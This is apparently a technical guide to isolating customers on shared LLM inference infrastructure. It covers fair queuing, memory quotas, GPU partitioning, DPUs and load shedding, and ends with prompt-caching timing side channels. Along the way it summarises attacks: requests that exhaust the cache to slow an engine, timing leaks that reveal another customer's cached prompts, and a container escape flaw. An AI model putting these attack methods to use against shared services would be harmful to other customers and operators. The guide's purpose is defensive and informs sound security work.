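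A small statistical model placed memory use in the correct one of ten ranges 87% of the time on the researchers' own test machine. The researchers also worked with a company to observe a production service, without attacking it. Accuracy was 77% when the service ran one copy of its model and 68% when a gateway alternated between two copies.

This side channel reveals how busy the engine is, but not what other customers write. An attacker who can tell how close the memory is to full still wastes less money. Timing can also reveal more than how busy the engine is, which the section on side channels covers.

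The gateway can hide the signal by releasing tokens in groups. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the attack less efficient, though they didn't measure by how much. Grouping alone may not be enough, because the number of tokens released each half second still reflects the engine's speed. Releasing tokens at a fixed pace hides more, but the pace has to be slow enough for the engine to keep up when it is busy, so at quiet times customers receive tokens more slowly than the engine could produce them.

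### Capping the length of requests

A cap on length is the easiest defense to install. Halving the cap cuts memory use by more than half, because memory use summed over time rises with the square of the length. In the table, lowering the cap from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens reduces the customer's need from more than the whole cache to about a quarter of it.

The cap has to cover the prompt as well as the answer, because a long prompt can fill a large amount of memory within seconds during prefill, while an answer takes minutes to do so.

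An operator can guarantee that the cache never overfills by also limiting how many requests run at once. If each request is capped at 8,192 tokens, 21 requests always fit in a 180,000-token cache. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, only five are sure to fit. When those five are ordinary requests of 1,000 tokens, the engine uses less than 3% of its cache while other customers wait. Most operators will therefore allow more requests than would fit if all of them reached the cap, and will need another way to handle the times when too many are long.

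Caps most affect customers whose work needs long answers, such as solving mathematical problems or analyzing a large body of code. On the Transformers server, Li and colleagues found that only a cap of 128 tokens kept performance stable, and that is too short for most uses. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the server did about as badly as with no cap. An operator with a faster engine can set a higher cap, but should calculate it from the engine's memory and speed.

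The cap can vary by customer and with available memory. A service could limit new accounts to 4,096 tokens and raise the cap for customers with a payment history, or temporarily lower everyone's cap when memory runs short.

The alternative of filtering out hostile prompts has worked poorly so far, although it would leave honest customers alone. Li and colleagues tried ending any answer that repeated the same short sequences of words too often. The service handled a few dozen more hostile requests before collapsing, and checking every answer slowed it down even before the attack took hold. Filters that look for strange prompts may miss attacks like the one by Wang and colleagues, who caused delays with prompts that read as ordinary text.

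### Fair queuing

Many services limit how many requests each customer can send per minute. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* that this wastes capacity, because the limit applies even when the accelerators are idle. They propose a scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), that lets customers use any free capacity and divides the service evenly when several want more.

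The engine keeps a counter of the service each customer has received. Prompt tokens and answer tokens have different weights, since answer tokens usually take more accelerator time. When the engine has room for another request, it takes the oldest request from the waiting customer with the lowest counter and adds the prompt's weighted token count to that counter. After every decode step, it adds the weighted count of the tokens just generated for each customer, so it doesn't need to predict how long an answer will be.

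When a customer with nothing in the queue sends a new request, VTC raises their counter to at least the lowest counter among the customers already waiting. Without this adjustment, a customer who had sent nothing for a day would return with a very low counter and could monopolize the engine until their counter caught up with the others.

Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal the service can become. For any two customers who both have requests waiting throughout some period, the difference in weighted tokens is at most

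2 × max(prompt weight × longest prompt, answer weight × M)

where M is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. The limit doesn't grow with time, so a customer who floods the service for a day gains no more than one who floods it for ten minutes. They also prove that no scheduler can guarantee a gap smaller than answer weight × M if it never interrupts running requests and never leaves usable memory idle. When the answer term is the larger one, VTC's limit is twice the best possible.

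For Qwen3-8B on the 48 GB card, M is about 180,000. If answer tokens count double, the limit is 2 × 2 × 180,000 = 720,000 weighted tokens, or 360,000 answer tokens. One customer can therefore get ahead of another by twice as many answer tokens as the cache holds before VTC corrects the imbalance.

That is a loose guarantee for someone waiting for a reply. Sheng and colleagues also limit how long a request can wait to start if its customer has nothing else waiting or running. With n customers and an engine that always completes at least a weighted tokens per second, the longest wait is

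2 × (n − 1) × max(prompt weight × longest prompt, answer weight × M) ÷ a

With ten customers and 4,000 weighted tokens per second, that comes to 2 × 9 × 360,000 ÷ 4,000, or 27 minutes. Real waits will nearly always be much shorter, but long waits are possible because VTC only decides which customer goes next, and that customer's request may still have to wait for running ones to finish and release their memory.

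Measurements confirm that fair shares don't guarantee quick replies. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedulers when one heavy customer shared an engine with others who used less than their share. Under the paper's own system, FairInference, the lighter customers had a TTFT of 3.2 seconds. Their TTFT was 28 times as long (about 90 seconds) under VTC, and 66 times as long under the widely used engine SGLang without fair queuing. Although VTC started replies sooner than SGLang did, it had the longest gaps between later tokens of any system tested.

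FairInference sets each token's deadline by estimating when the customer would have received it with a private share of the hardware, then adding a delay that the operator chooses. The scheduler works on the most urgent requests first and won't start a new prompt if that would make answers in progress miss their deadlines. This addresses the right problem, but the guarantee fails if prompts arrive too fast, and customers with small workloads aren't guaranteed the speed they would have had alone. Bali and colleagues used a performance model to estimate what a private share would deliver, since they couldn't divide a GPU that precisely.

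*Equinox* (2025) argues that a token count can't be a universal measure of fairness, because many short requests and a few long ones can total the same number of tokens but put very different demands on the engine. Memory use supports this. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens and one answer of 8,000 add the same amount to a VTC counter, but the long answer uses 16 times as much memory over time as the short ones combined. Sheng and colleagues allow other formulas for the counter, so an operator could give each token more weight as an answer gets longer.

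### Interrupting long answers

Li and colleagues tested a VTC-based defense against their own attack, and the defense kept the service running. In their version, unlike the original, the engine pauses a request after it has generated 1,024 tokens, saves its cache and sends it to the back of the queue. The result is good evidence for interrupting long answers, but it doesn't show that the original VTC would have stopped the attack.

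The paper isn't entirely clear about what was tested. It describes the limit once as a pause, but elsewhere it says that the engine ends the answer at the limit, which would make the limit just an output cap.

If the engine does pause answers, a 16,384-token answer stops 15 times. On Qwen3-8B, moving its cache out of GPU memory and back each time would transfer about 36 GB in total, which takes around a second and a half at 25 GB per second. That is minor for an answer that takes more than nine minutes to write. Waiting in the queue would add a longer delay, totaling 75 seconds if the request waits five seconds after each pause.

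Li and colleagues found that honest users' requests for long answers slowed significantly. They also warned that several attackers working at once could still fill the queue.

### Letting small requests past a blocked one

Suppose the request at the front of the queue needs 30,000 tokens of memory and only 20,000 are free. Fifteen requests behind it need 1,000 each. By default, vLLM admits none of them, although all 15 would fit. A scheduler that skips the blocked request can start them immediately, which removes most of the first-token delay that a full cache causes.

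If the scheduler lets small requests skip ahead of a large one, the large request may never start, because the small ones keep taking memory as it becomes free. The scheduler needs a limit, such as allowing skipping for 30 seconds and then reserving freed memory until the large request fits. An attacker could also send small requests to take the freed memory, so skipping works best alongside fair queuing, which decides whose small requests go first.

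Skipping doesn't stop preemption, and customers whose answers are already in progress still get their tokens slowly. For them, it matters which request the engine evicts. Evicting the newest request often unfairly delays a customer who has just arrived. The engine could instead evict from whichever customer holds the most memory, as FairInference does while generating answers. Honest customers with long documents will sometimes be the largest users, and their answers will be delayed while the engine recomputes the evicted work.

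### Memory quotas for each paying customer

A quota limits how much of the cache one customer can hold at once. It addresses the shortage directly, but operators may have to build it themselves. *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang both treat the cache as a single pool, with no setting for dividing it among classes of customers.

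The gateway can enforce an approximate quota without changes to the engine. For each customer, it can add up the prompt lengths and maximum answer lengths of all running requests, and hold back any new request that would exceed the quota. This estimate will often be too high, because many customers allow for a long answer and get a short one, but the gateway can correct it when each answer finishes.

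Overestimating how many tokens requests will use can make an engine reject requests it has room for. SGLang, according to Wang and colleagues, reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens for each request it admits. About 44 requests could therefore reserve all of a 180,000-token cache. If each ended up using 500 tokens, the engine would turn new requests away with 88% of the cache empty. In Wang and colleagues' SGLang tests on Gemma3-12B, an older and simpler attack did more harm than Fill and Squeeze.

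The size of the quota is a compromise between sharing the cache evenly and using all of it. If 20 customers each get an equal, fixed share of 180,000 tokens, nobody can exceed 9,000, even at night when the engine is otherwise idle. If each can use up to a quarter, or 45,000 tokens, a customer can run one request of 32,768 tokens or 45 ordinary ones. Three customers at their limits then leave a quarter of the cache for the rest, and four fill it. Sheng and colleagues describe the same compromise for VTC, where limiting each customer's memory makes the service more even but can leave some memory unused.

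FairInference reserves only part of each customer's fair share and lets others borrow the rest. The reserved part is the fair share minus what the engine could recompute within an acceptable delay. For example, if a customer's fair share is 18,000 tokens and the engine can recompute 12,000 within that delay, the engine protects only 6,000 from eviction. This leaves less memory idle than reserving the full share, but it depends on good estimates of recomputation time.

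A quota has to apply to whoever pays, because an attacker can open many accounts. Suppose ten customers, one of them hostile, share an engine that uses VTC. If each has one account and all are busy, the attacker gets a tenth of the service. If the attacker opens ten accounts and keeps them all busy, it gets 10 of 19 shares, or 53%. Per-account quotas and rate limits have the same weakness.

The operator can group accounts by company, contract or payment method, and give new customers small quotas until they have paid a few bills. The small quotas also restrict honest newcomers with large projects. A reseller is one paying customer but may represent thousands of users. If one of those users is hostile, the reseller's quota protects other customers but not the reseller's other users, so resellers need to limit each user's share.

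### Rejecting work during an overload

Shared accelerators can run out of capacity even when no single customer is at fault. OpenAI (2026) reports that on February 10, 2026, demand exceeded capacity in one of the groups of engines that served GPT-5.2 to paying ChatGPT customers, and conversations failed at elevated rates for about 105 minutes. The group had less spare capacity than its operators expected because engines had been moved earlier and capacity hadn't fully recovered.

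Fair queuing and quotas couldn't have prevented this overload, because total demand could have been too high even if every customer had stayed within a fair share. OpenAI's engineers turned on load shedding, which rejects some requests so that the service can complete the rest. They also disabled some automatic retries, moved compatible capacity to the affected group and started more engines.

Rejecting some requests when a service is overloaded keeps the wait short for the rest. Suppose a service can complete 100 requests per second and 110 arrive. The queue grows by 10 every second, so after ten minutes it holds 6,000 requests and each new one waits a minute. After an hour the wait is six minutes. Many customers will have given up by then, and the engines will be generating answers that nobody reads. If the gateway rejects 10 requests per second from the start, the other 100 get prompt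 replies.

Retries can undo this. If a program retries each rejected request three times within the same second, the gateway may have to handle 40 attempts instead of the original 10. Returning an error that includes a wait time is better than returning one that leads the program to retry immediately.

If the gateway has to reject a request, it should do so before prefill, when the request has used almost no compute. Stopping an answer halfway frees memory sooner but throws away the work already done. An operator can reasonably reject requests from customers above their fair share first, then work that can wait, such as overnight processing. Rejecting at random is simpler, but a customer who sends 90% of the traffic still gets 90% of the service.

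For language models, the number of requests is a poor signal for when to start. A hundred waiting requests could contain 20,000 tokens or 3 million. The gateway should estimate the waiting work in tokens and compare it with the engines' recent speed and free cache, without relying on the control plane.

### Giving customers separate engines

The strongest protection is to give each customer their own engines, so that nobody else's requests can fill the cache or slow the decode steps. The drawback is idle hardware, since a customer who needs a tenth of an engine on average still has to pay for a whole one, and probably two in case one fails. Dividing a single GPU among customers is cheaper, and the next section covers how well that works.

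Operators can also separate requests by type of work instead of by customer. For example, requests above 8,000 tokens could go to their own group of engines. A customer sending long requests could then delay only others with long requests. The engines for short requests could safely run many at once, because no request there could grow very large.

A service can also assign each customer to two engines out of ten. There are 45 possible pairs, so a hostile customer who fills both of their engines blocks only about one in 45 of the others. About 36% of the others share one engine with the attacker and can still use their second one if it has room. The Kubernetes API server protects quiet accounts similarly, by assigning each account a few of its queues. However, no customer can use more than two engines, even when the other eight are idle.

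Separate groups are also harder to manage in an emergency. During the February 2026 overload, OpenAI moved some capacity between service tiers that had incompatible configurations. This caused additional errors, including for customers of the cheaper ChatGPT Go plan, until engineers removed the transferred capacity. An operator who plans to lend engines from one group to another should keep the groups' configurations compatible and practice the move.

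## Choosing how much hardware to separate

Two customers who have their own engines may still share a GPU, a machine or a network. An operator can separate them at seven levels, listed here from weakest to strongest. The same levels apply to an engine and a control-plane program. (PCIe is the connection that carries data between a machine's processors, GPUs and network cards.)

| Boundary | What neighbors still share |
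|---|---|
| Processes | The operating system and all the hardware: GPU compute units, cache and memory bandwidth, host CPU, PCIe, GPU-to-GPU links, network and power |
| Containers | The same, although the operator can give each container its own CPU cores |
| Virtual machines | Any hardware that the operator doesn't assign to one of them, but not the operating system |
| Shared GPU time | The GPU's compute units in turn, its memory, and everything outside the GPU |
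| Fixed GPU partitions | Host CPU, PCIe, network and the GPU's power limit |
| Whole machines | The network and the building's power |
| Separate clusters | Whatever network and power supply the clusters have in common |

The order is approximate because these boundaries separate different things. Processes, containers and virtual machines control what a program can reach on the host machine. Shared GPU time and fixed partitions control how programs divide a GPU. An operator usually must choose one from each group. A virtual machine with a whole GPU to itself is better protected than a container with a GPU partition.

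### Why a container is a weak boundary

An operating system gives each process its own memory, but processes on one machine can often read the same files and use the same network. A container restricts its programs to their own files, network addresses and share of the CPU. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container.

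GPU containers have another weak point, because software with high privileges on the host has to connect each container to the GPU. For NVIDIA's GPUs, this software is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266, on July 17, 2025 (GCVE, 2025). Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit mishandled hooks, which are programs that run while a container starts, so an attacker could escape the container and potentially gain root access (full control) on the host.

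The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* called the flaw a severe threat to managed AI clouds. These clouds may run containers from several customers on one GPU machine, and an attacker with root access could read or change all of them. A customer who can only send prompts has no container to escape from, so the flaw matters most to services that run customers' own code and to any operator where an intruder has gained permission to start containers.

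NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which installs GPU software on Kubernetes nodes. Anyone using the toolkit should install the fix but also expect more flaws of this kind, because the toolkit needs privileges on the host to work.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so if each customer has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container gets control of only that customer's machine. To reach another customer, the attacker needs a second flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Kubernetes nodes in a cloud are often virtual machines already, but they don't separate customers who share a node. If one node runs pods from 20 customers, a container escape exposes all 20.

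Virtual machines don't prevent slowdowns unless the operator reserves hardware for them. Chung and colleagues note that clouds and clusters commonly give each job a fixed number of CPU cores, often by a simple rule such as four per GPU. This keeps customers from taking each other's cores, but Chung and colleagues also found that four is at the bottom of the range an engine needs. A customer with a strict allocation can therefore have a slow engine even when no other customer is taking its cores.

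### Taking turns on a GPU

Time-slicing is the cheapest way to share a GPU. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU runs one program's work at a time and rotates among the programs. It does no computing while it switches, so if two engines are always busy, each gets less than half of the GPU's normal output.

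NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* describes how an administrator can let several pods share one GPU by presenting it as several GPUs. Kubernetes then places pods on it without checking how much GPU memory each needs. If the first engine claims 90% of the memory when it starts, a second engine will probably fail to start. NVIDIA warns that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation, so one pod's error may disrupt the others.

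Time-slicing lets a busy program use the whole GPU while its neighbors are idle. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends it for workloads with low GPU use, such as inference services that sit idle between requests. Time-slicing makes sense for a company's internal test models, where the users trust each other and can tolerate delays. It is unsuitable for separating paying customers, because a hostile customer can keep the GPU constantly busy.

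NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time on different compute units, so they don't have to take turns. They still share the GPU's cache, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. A program that uses a lot of bandwidth can therefore slow an engine's decode steps even if the two never use the same compute unit.

More seriously, Schieffer and colleagues point out that if one program causes a fatal GPU fault, every other MPS program running on that GPU also gets an error. A hostile customer who could run code could crash other customers' programs on purpose. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, part of its current GPU partitioning guide, describes MPS as a tool for cooperating programs. One operator could reasonably use it to run two of its own small models on one card.

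### Fixed partitions

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU in hardware. According to NVIDIA, the GPU's memory, with the matching cache and memory controllers, is divided into eight slices, and its compute units into seven. An administrator combines slices into at most seven partitions. On an 80 GB H100, for example, a partition called "2g.20gb" has two compute slices and 20 GB of memory. NVIDIA says MIG is available on recent data-center GPUs, including the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations.

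NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* says that each partition has its own path through the memory system, including its own cache banks and memory controllers. A workload that uses all of its partition's memory bandwidth therefore shouldn't slow decode steps in other partitions. An error in one partition also leaves the others running, which neither time-slicing nor MPS can guarantee.

A "MIG instance" can be a whole partition, which NVIDIA calls a GPU instance, or one of several compute instances that an administrator has created within a partition. Those compute instances have their own compute units but share the partition's memory and cache, so this arrangement is much closer to MPS than to separate partitions. A customer buying a MIG instance should ask which kind it is.

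MIG can also share a GPU more efficiently than time-slicing when the models are small. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* reports about 1.00 requests per second per A100 GPU with MIG for a voice application, and 0.76 with time-slicing. NVIDIA was testing its own products. Speech models use little memory, so the test doesn't show how a large language model would perform.

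### What partitions don't separate

All the partitions on a GPU share one power budget. A listing in Scaleway's *How to use the NVIDIA MIG technology on GPU Instances* shows a single limit of 350 watts for an H100 PCIe card, whether or not it is partitioned. When the partitions together reach the limit, the GPU slows its clock, which delays tokens even for customers who have done nothing unusual. Schieffer and colleagues describe this power throttling as the main source of interference they found between partitions.

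It can be hard to tell which customer caused the throttling. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) uses a model based on benchmarks to divide a GPU's total power among its partitions, because some of that power keeps the card running and doesn't belong to any one customer. An operator should at least record when the card throttles, or these slowdowns will look like engine faults.

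Partitions also share the GPU's PCIe connection to the rest of the machine. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija, 2025) tested vLLM with a 7-billion-parameter model while one neighbor moved large files between storage and GPUs and another trained a model. With fixed partitions, the 99th-percentile TTFT was 232 milliseconds. The researchers then added a program that resized partitions, moved the engine away from busy PCIe routes and limited the neighbors' disk traffic. This lowered the 99th-percentile TTFT to 199 milliseconds but reduced throughput by about 4%.

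This is modest evidence. Darzi and colleagues don't report the delay without neighbors, so we can't tell how much of the 232 milliseconds came from interference. They also describe their AWS machines as having 80 GB A100 cards, although AWS lists that machine type with 40 GB cards. Neither problem affects the finding that PCIe stays shared, which follows from how the hardware works.

An ordinary decode step sends very little over PCIe because a token is only a few bytes. Contention matters more when engines load weights or move KV caches to the host's memory. The extreme case is a system that keeps the weights outside the GPU. *C2CServe* (2026) does this on machines with NVLink-C2C, a fast CPU-GPU connection, and finds that traffic from neighboring partitions can become a major bottleneck. At the connection's maximum of 450 GB per second, reading a 16.4 GB model for one decode step takes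 36 milliseconds. If two partitions each read such a model at the same time, each read takes about 73 milliseconds.

MIG also leaves one small part of the memory system shared. GPUs cache recent memory address translations in a TLB, and *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) cites a study which found that partitions share the TLB's last level. The section on side channels covers what a neighbor could learn from that.

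### Practical limits of partitions

A model has to fit inside one MIG partition. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* says that MIG doesn't support NCCL, the library that GPUs normally use to exchange results when they share a model. It also says that MIG doesn't support direct transfers between partitions on different GPUs. A model that needs several GPUs therefore can't use MIG, so partitions are mainly useful for small models.

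An administrator can resize a partition only while it is idle. Darzi and colleagues found that resizing took about 18 seconds. The engine then has to restart, which can take a minute or more. Another copy has to handle the engine's requests in the meantime.

Free slices can also be in the wrong places. According to Scaleway's listing, a 40 GB partition on an 80 GB H100 has to begin at memory position 0 or 4. If one 10 GB partition occupies position 1 and another position 5, a 40 GB partition won't fit, even though 60 GB is free. The operator first has to move the engine running in one of the 10 GB partitions.

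Scaleway also warns that partitions disappear when a machine reboots. If the control plane recreates them, a machine that reboots during a control-plane outage has no partitions for its engines to use. The operator should store the partition layout on the machine's own disk and have a local program restore it at startup.

### What partitioning costs an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose three customers use Qwen3-8B on an 80 GB H100. The model's weights take up 16.4 GB. The table leaves out the engine's runtime overhead and assumes 147,456 bytes of KV cache per token, as earlier.

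| Layout | Total memory for KV cache | Tokens that fit in each engine's cache |
|---|---|---|
| One engine on the whole GPU | 63.6 GB | 431,000 |
| Two 40 GB partitions | 47.2 GB | 160,000 |
| Three 20 GB partitions | 10.8 GB | 24,000 |
| Seven 10 GB partitions | None, because the weights don't fit | None |

One copy of the model leaves about 64 GB for the cache, while three 20 GB partitions leave about 11 GB in total, or 83% less. The main reason is that each partition holds its own copy of the weights, and the two extra copies take 32.8 GB. The other 20 GB of the loss is memory that the three partitions don't cover.

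NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* also lists a configuration of four 20 GB partitions with one compute slice each. These would leave 14.4 GB for the cache but use only four of the seven compute slices.

With three partitions, no engine could hold a single request of 32,768 tokens, the model's normal limit. Scaleway lists a "20 GB" partition as 19.5 GiB, or 20.9 GB, which has room for only about 31,000 tokens even with no runtime overhead. If the partition is exactly 20 GB and overhead limits the engine to 90% of it, 1.6 GB is left for the cache, enough for about 11,000 tokens.

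Decoding slows down too. Schieffer and colleagues report memory bandwidth on a slightly larger H100 of 3,175 GiB per second for the whole GPU and 812 GiB per second for a quarter of it. Reading 16.4 GB of weights therefore takes about 5 milliseconds on the whole GPU and 19 on the quarter. An engine has to read the weights for every step, so a customer with a quarter of the GPU can't receive tokens faster than about one every 19 milliseconds, even when the other partitions are idle.

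A shared engine with quotas is usually the better choice for customers who use the same model and can only send prompts. A quota of a quarter of the shared cache gives each customer up to about 108,000 tokens, more than four times what a 20 GB partition offers. However, one customer's long prompt can still delay another's tokens, which partitions would prevent.

Partitions make more sense when customers use different models, because the GPU would have to store several sets of weights anyway. Smaller weights also help. Schieffer and colleagues used an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B to fit it into their GPU's smallest partition, which reduced quality somewhat. If an 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B used half as much memory, three 20 GB partitions would have a total of about 35 GB for their caches instead of 11 GB.

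### Whole GPUs, machines and clusters

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes competition for its compute units, cache, memory bandwidth and power limit. The customers still share the host's CPU and PCIe routes if their GPUs are in one machine. *LatencyPrism* (2026) simulates several GPUs and fast network cards competing for PCIe capacity this way, where one device's traffic can leave too little for another.

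Virtual machines are harder to use for models that need several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Multi-vGPU and P2P* says that virtual GPUs can exchange data directly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, only if they use time-slicing, which rules out those based on MIG. A customer with a large model therefore needs whole GPUs, and preferably all the GPUs that share those links, so that no other customer's traffic crosses them.

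Giving each customer a whole machine also stops customers from competing for the host CPU and PCIe, and it limits the damage from a container escape to one customer's machine. But customers pay for any GPUs they can't use. The H100 machine on AWS's list of instance types that support MIG has eight GPUs, so a customer who needs one would pay for seven idle ones.

Putting the two planes on separate machines costs relatively little, because the Kubernetes API server, the autoscaler and the deployment system don't need GPUs and can run on a few ordinary machines. Running them on GPU machines to save that money wouldn't be worth it, since other busy workloads on the same machine can slow an inference engine considerably.

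Even when each customer has its own machines, customers in one cluster share a control plane. An intruder who takes over a machine also gets whatever credentials it holds for the Kubernetes API server. Separate clusters limit the damage, because credentials from one shouldn't work on another.

### Moving management onto a separate card

Each GPU machine needs management software on or next to it to connect it to the network and storage, start its virtual machines and carry out the control plane's instructions. Traditionally this software ran on the host's processors, where it took processor time from customers' programs and anyone who broke out of a virtual machine could reach it.

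AWS moved this work to separate hardware called the Nitro System. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) recounts that AWS put networking on a card in 2013 and its main storage service on one in 2014. By 2017, AWS had also moved the remaining input and output work and the control-plane software. The only part left on the host's processors is a small hypervisor that keeps the virtual machines apart.

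*The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) describes one of the cards, the Nitro Controller, as the only path between a server and the control planes for virtual servers, storage and private networks (chapter *The components of the Nitro System*). A program on the host therefore has no direct route to those control planes.

AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that Nitro components never start a connection to a control plane during normal operation. They wait for commands, check the parameters, act and return the results. So if thousands of servers restart or malfunction together, their Nitro components can't overload the control plane by all calling it at once, the way the telemetry agents on OpenAI's nodes did.

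The cards also control the server and handle its network and storage traffic independently of the main processors and memory, so this work no longer competes with an engine for CPU time. AWS says customers get practically all of a server's resources as a result.

That claim covers only AWS's own management software. If an operator runs Kubernetes on these servers, the kubelet, monitoring agents and any other Kubernetes programs still share processors with the engine. Reserving CPU cores for the engine is therefore as necessary on Nitro servers as anywhere else.

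### Running such a card yourself

Operators with their own machines can buy a similar device called a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. NVIDIA's version is called BlueField. Whether it provides any separation depends on its mode, and NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three.

In NIC mode, the card works as an ordinary network adapter, and on BlueField-3 its processors are off. NVIDIA ships its BlueField-3 SuperNICs in this mode.

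In DPU mode, the card's processors run a virtual switch that controls all traffic to and from the host. The virtual switch examines the first packet of each new connection and can then install a rule that lets the card's switching hardware handle the rest. This takes network processing off the host CPU.

However, DPU mode relies on the host being trustworthy. By default, an administrator on the host can change the card to NIC mode, which turns off the virtual switch after a reset. An intruder with root access could presumably do the same. DPU mode therefore reduces contention but provides little protection against someone who has taken over the host.

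Zero Trust mode runs the same services but prevents the host from managing the card. The host can't change the mode, and the operator can also stop it from installing firmware, reading hardware counters or using RShim, a direct interface to the card. These restrictions are set individually, so someone has to check that each one is on. According to NVIDIA's documentation for *mlxprivhost*, the tool that sets them, the restrictions take effect immediately, except that turning off RShim requires a power cycle, so that interface may stay open until the machine has had one.

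This mode is especially useful when customers get whole machines without a hypervisor. These customers may have root access to the host's operating system, which lets them bypass firewall rules there but not rules on the card. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN DPU Service* (2026) describes how to set up BlueField-3 cards this way.

Customer requests pass through the card, so it becomes part of the data plane. NVIDIA says the host has no network access at startup until the virtual switch loads its rules, so a machine with a faulty card can't serve requests. If the virtual switch fails later, connections that already have rules can probably continue, while new ones fail. A gateway that keeps long-lived connections to its engines would detect the failure later than one that opens a connection for each request. Operators should test this failure behavior before relying on it.

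A DPU usually shares PCIe connections with the GPUs, so it doesn't remove contention for PCIe. It also doesn't affect tokenization or the engine's scheduler, which stay on the host CPU. An operator whose only problem is slow engines should add CPU cores before buying DPUs.

### The trust that moves to the card

Whoever controls the card can cut off the machine's network, redirect its traffic, and read any traffic that isn't encrypted. An attacker who finds a flaw in the card's software may be able to use it on every machine in the fleet. The operator also has to update another operating system on each machine.

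Nitro customers have to trust AWS with this. AWS says that the Nitro Controller checks the integrity of system software at startup, and that it has applied formal methods, or mathematical checks, to the earliest startup code. In its slides, AWS (2026) says that the security company NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's security claims about it. AWS also announces the Nitro Isolation Engine, with formally verified separation between virtual machines.

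This is more assurance than most operators could produce for their own cards, though AWS is summarizing the evidence for its own product. The verification also doesn't extend inside the virtual machine, so if an operator runs several customers' containers in one, AWS's proof doesn't show that those containers are safe from each other. Encrypted and attested inference (covered in the section on managing inference machines) can reduce how much a customer has to trust the card and its owner.

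### Choosing by threat and budget

An operator should first decide whether customers can run their own code or only send prompts. If they can only send prompts, limits in the gateway and engine handle most problems at little cost. If they can run code, each customer needs at least a separate virtual machine. If several rows of the table apply to one service, the operator needs the measures from all of them.

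| Threat | On a small budget | On a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of one model overload a shared engine | Fair queuing and memory quotas | Whole GPUs for the largest customers |
| Customers with different small models slow each other down | MIG partitions with room for each model's weights and cache | A whole GPU and reserved CPU cores for each customer |
| Customers run hostile code | A virtual machine for each customer, with a MIG partition or a whole GPU | A whole machine for each customer, with a DPU in Zero Trust mode |
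| An intruder takes over a GPU machine | A control plane on other machines, and no credentials on the GPU machine that it doesn't need | Separate clusters with separate credentials, and DPUs in Zero Trust mode |
| Management software slows the engines | Reserved CPU cores, with CPU-heavy programs on ordinary machines | A card for network, storage and management work |
| A control-plane fault spreads | A control plane on a few ordinary machines, and engines that can run without it | Several clusters that the operator updates one at a time |

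## Closing side channels between tenants and planes

Two customers can learn each other's secrets from the timing of resources they share, even if neither noticeably slows the other down. These resources may include stored results from earlier prompts, a GPU, a network path, or the software that monitors the service. Moving the control plane to its own machines helps mainly with the monitoring software, and the other three each need a different remedy.

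### How stored prompts leak

Many prompts begin with the same text. For example, a company might put 1,000 tokens of instructions before every question to its assistant. With prefix caching, an engine keeps the keys and values from a finished request and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same tokens. This doesn't change what the model computes, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. For the same reason, two prompts that differ in their first word can't share any keys or values.

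vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. A new prompt reuses stored blocks up to the first one that doesn't match. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, explains that engines compute these labels from the tokens alone, with nothing about who sent them. One customer's prompt can therefore reuse another customer's blocks.

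Reusing a cached prompt saves enough time for other customers to measure. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that reusing 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. A customer whose prompt gets an unusually fast first token can infer that somebody recently sent a prompt that began the same way. Providers say they keep cached prompts for five minutes to 24 hours.

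*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported timing leaks from shared caches and GPU memory allocation. These leaks alone don't show that commercial services were exposed, because a service can keep each customer's cache separate without disclosing it.

### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by acting as both customers. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so an accidental match with anyone else's prompt was practically impossible. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to first token. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for completely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

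In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organization, as the companies' documentation stated. One of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, shared its cache among all customers until OpenAI fixed it. At least five providers made changes after they were contacted by Gu and colleagues.

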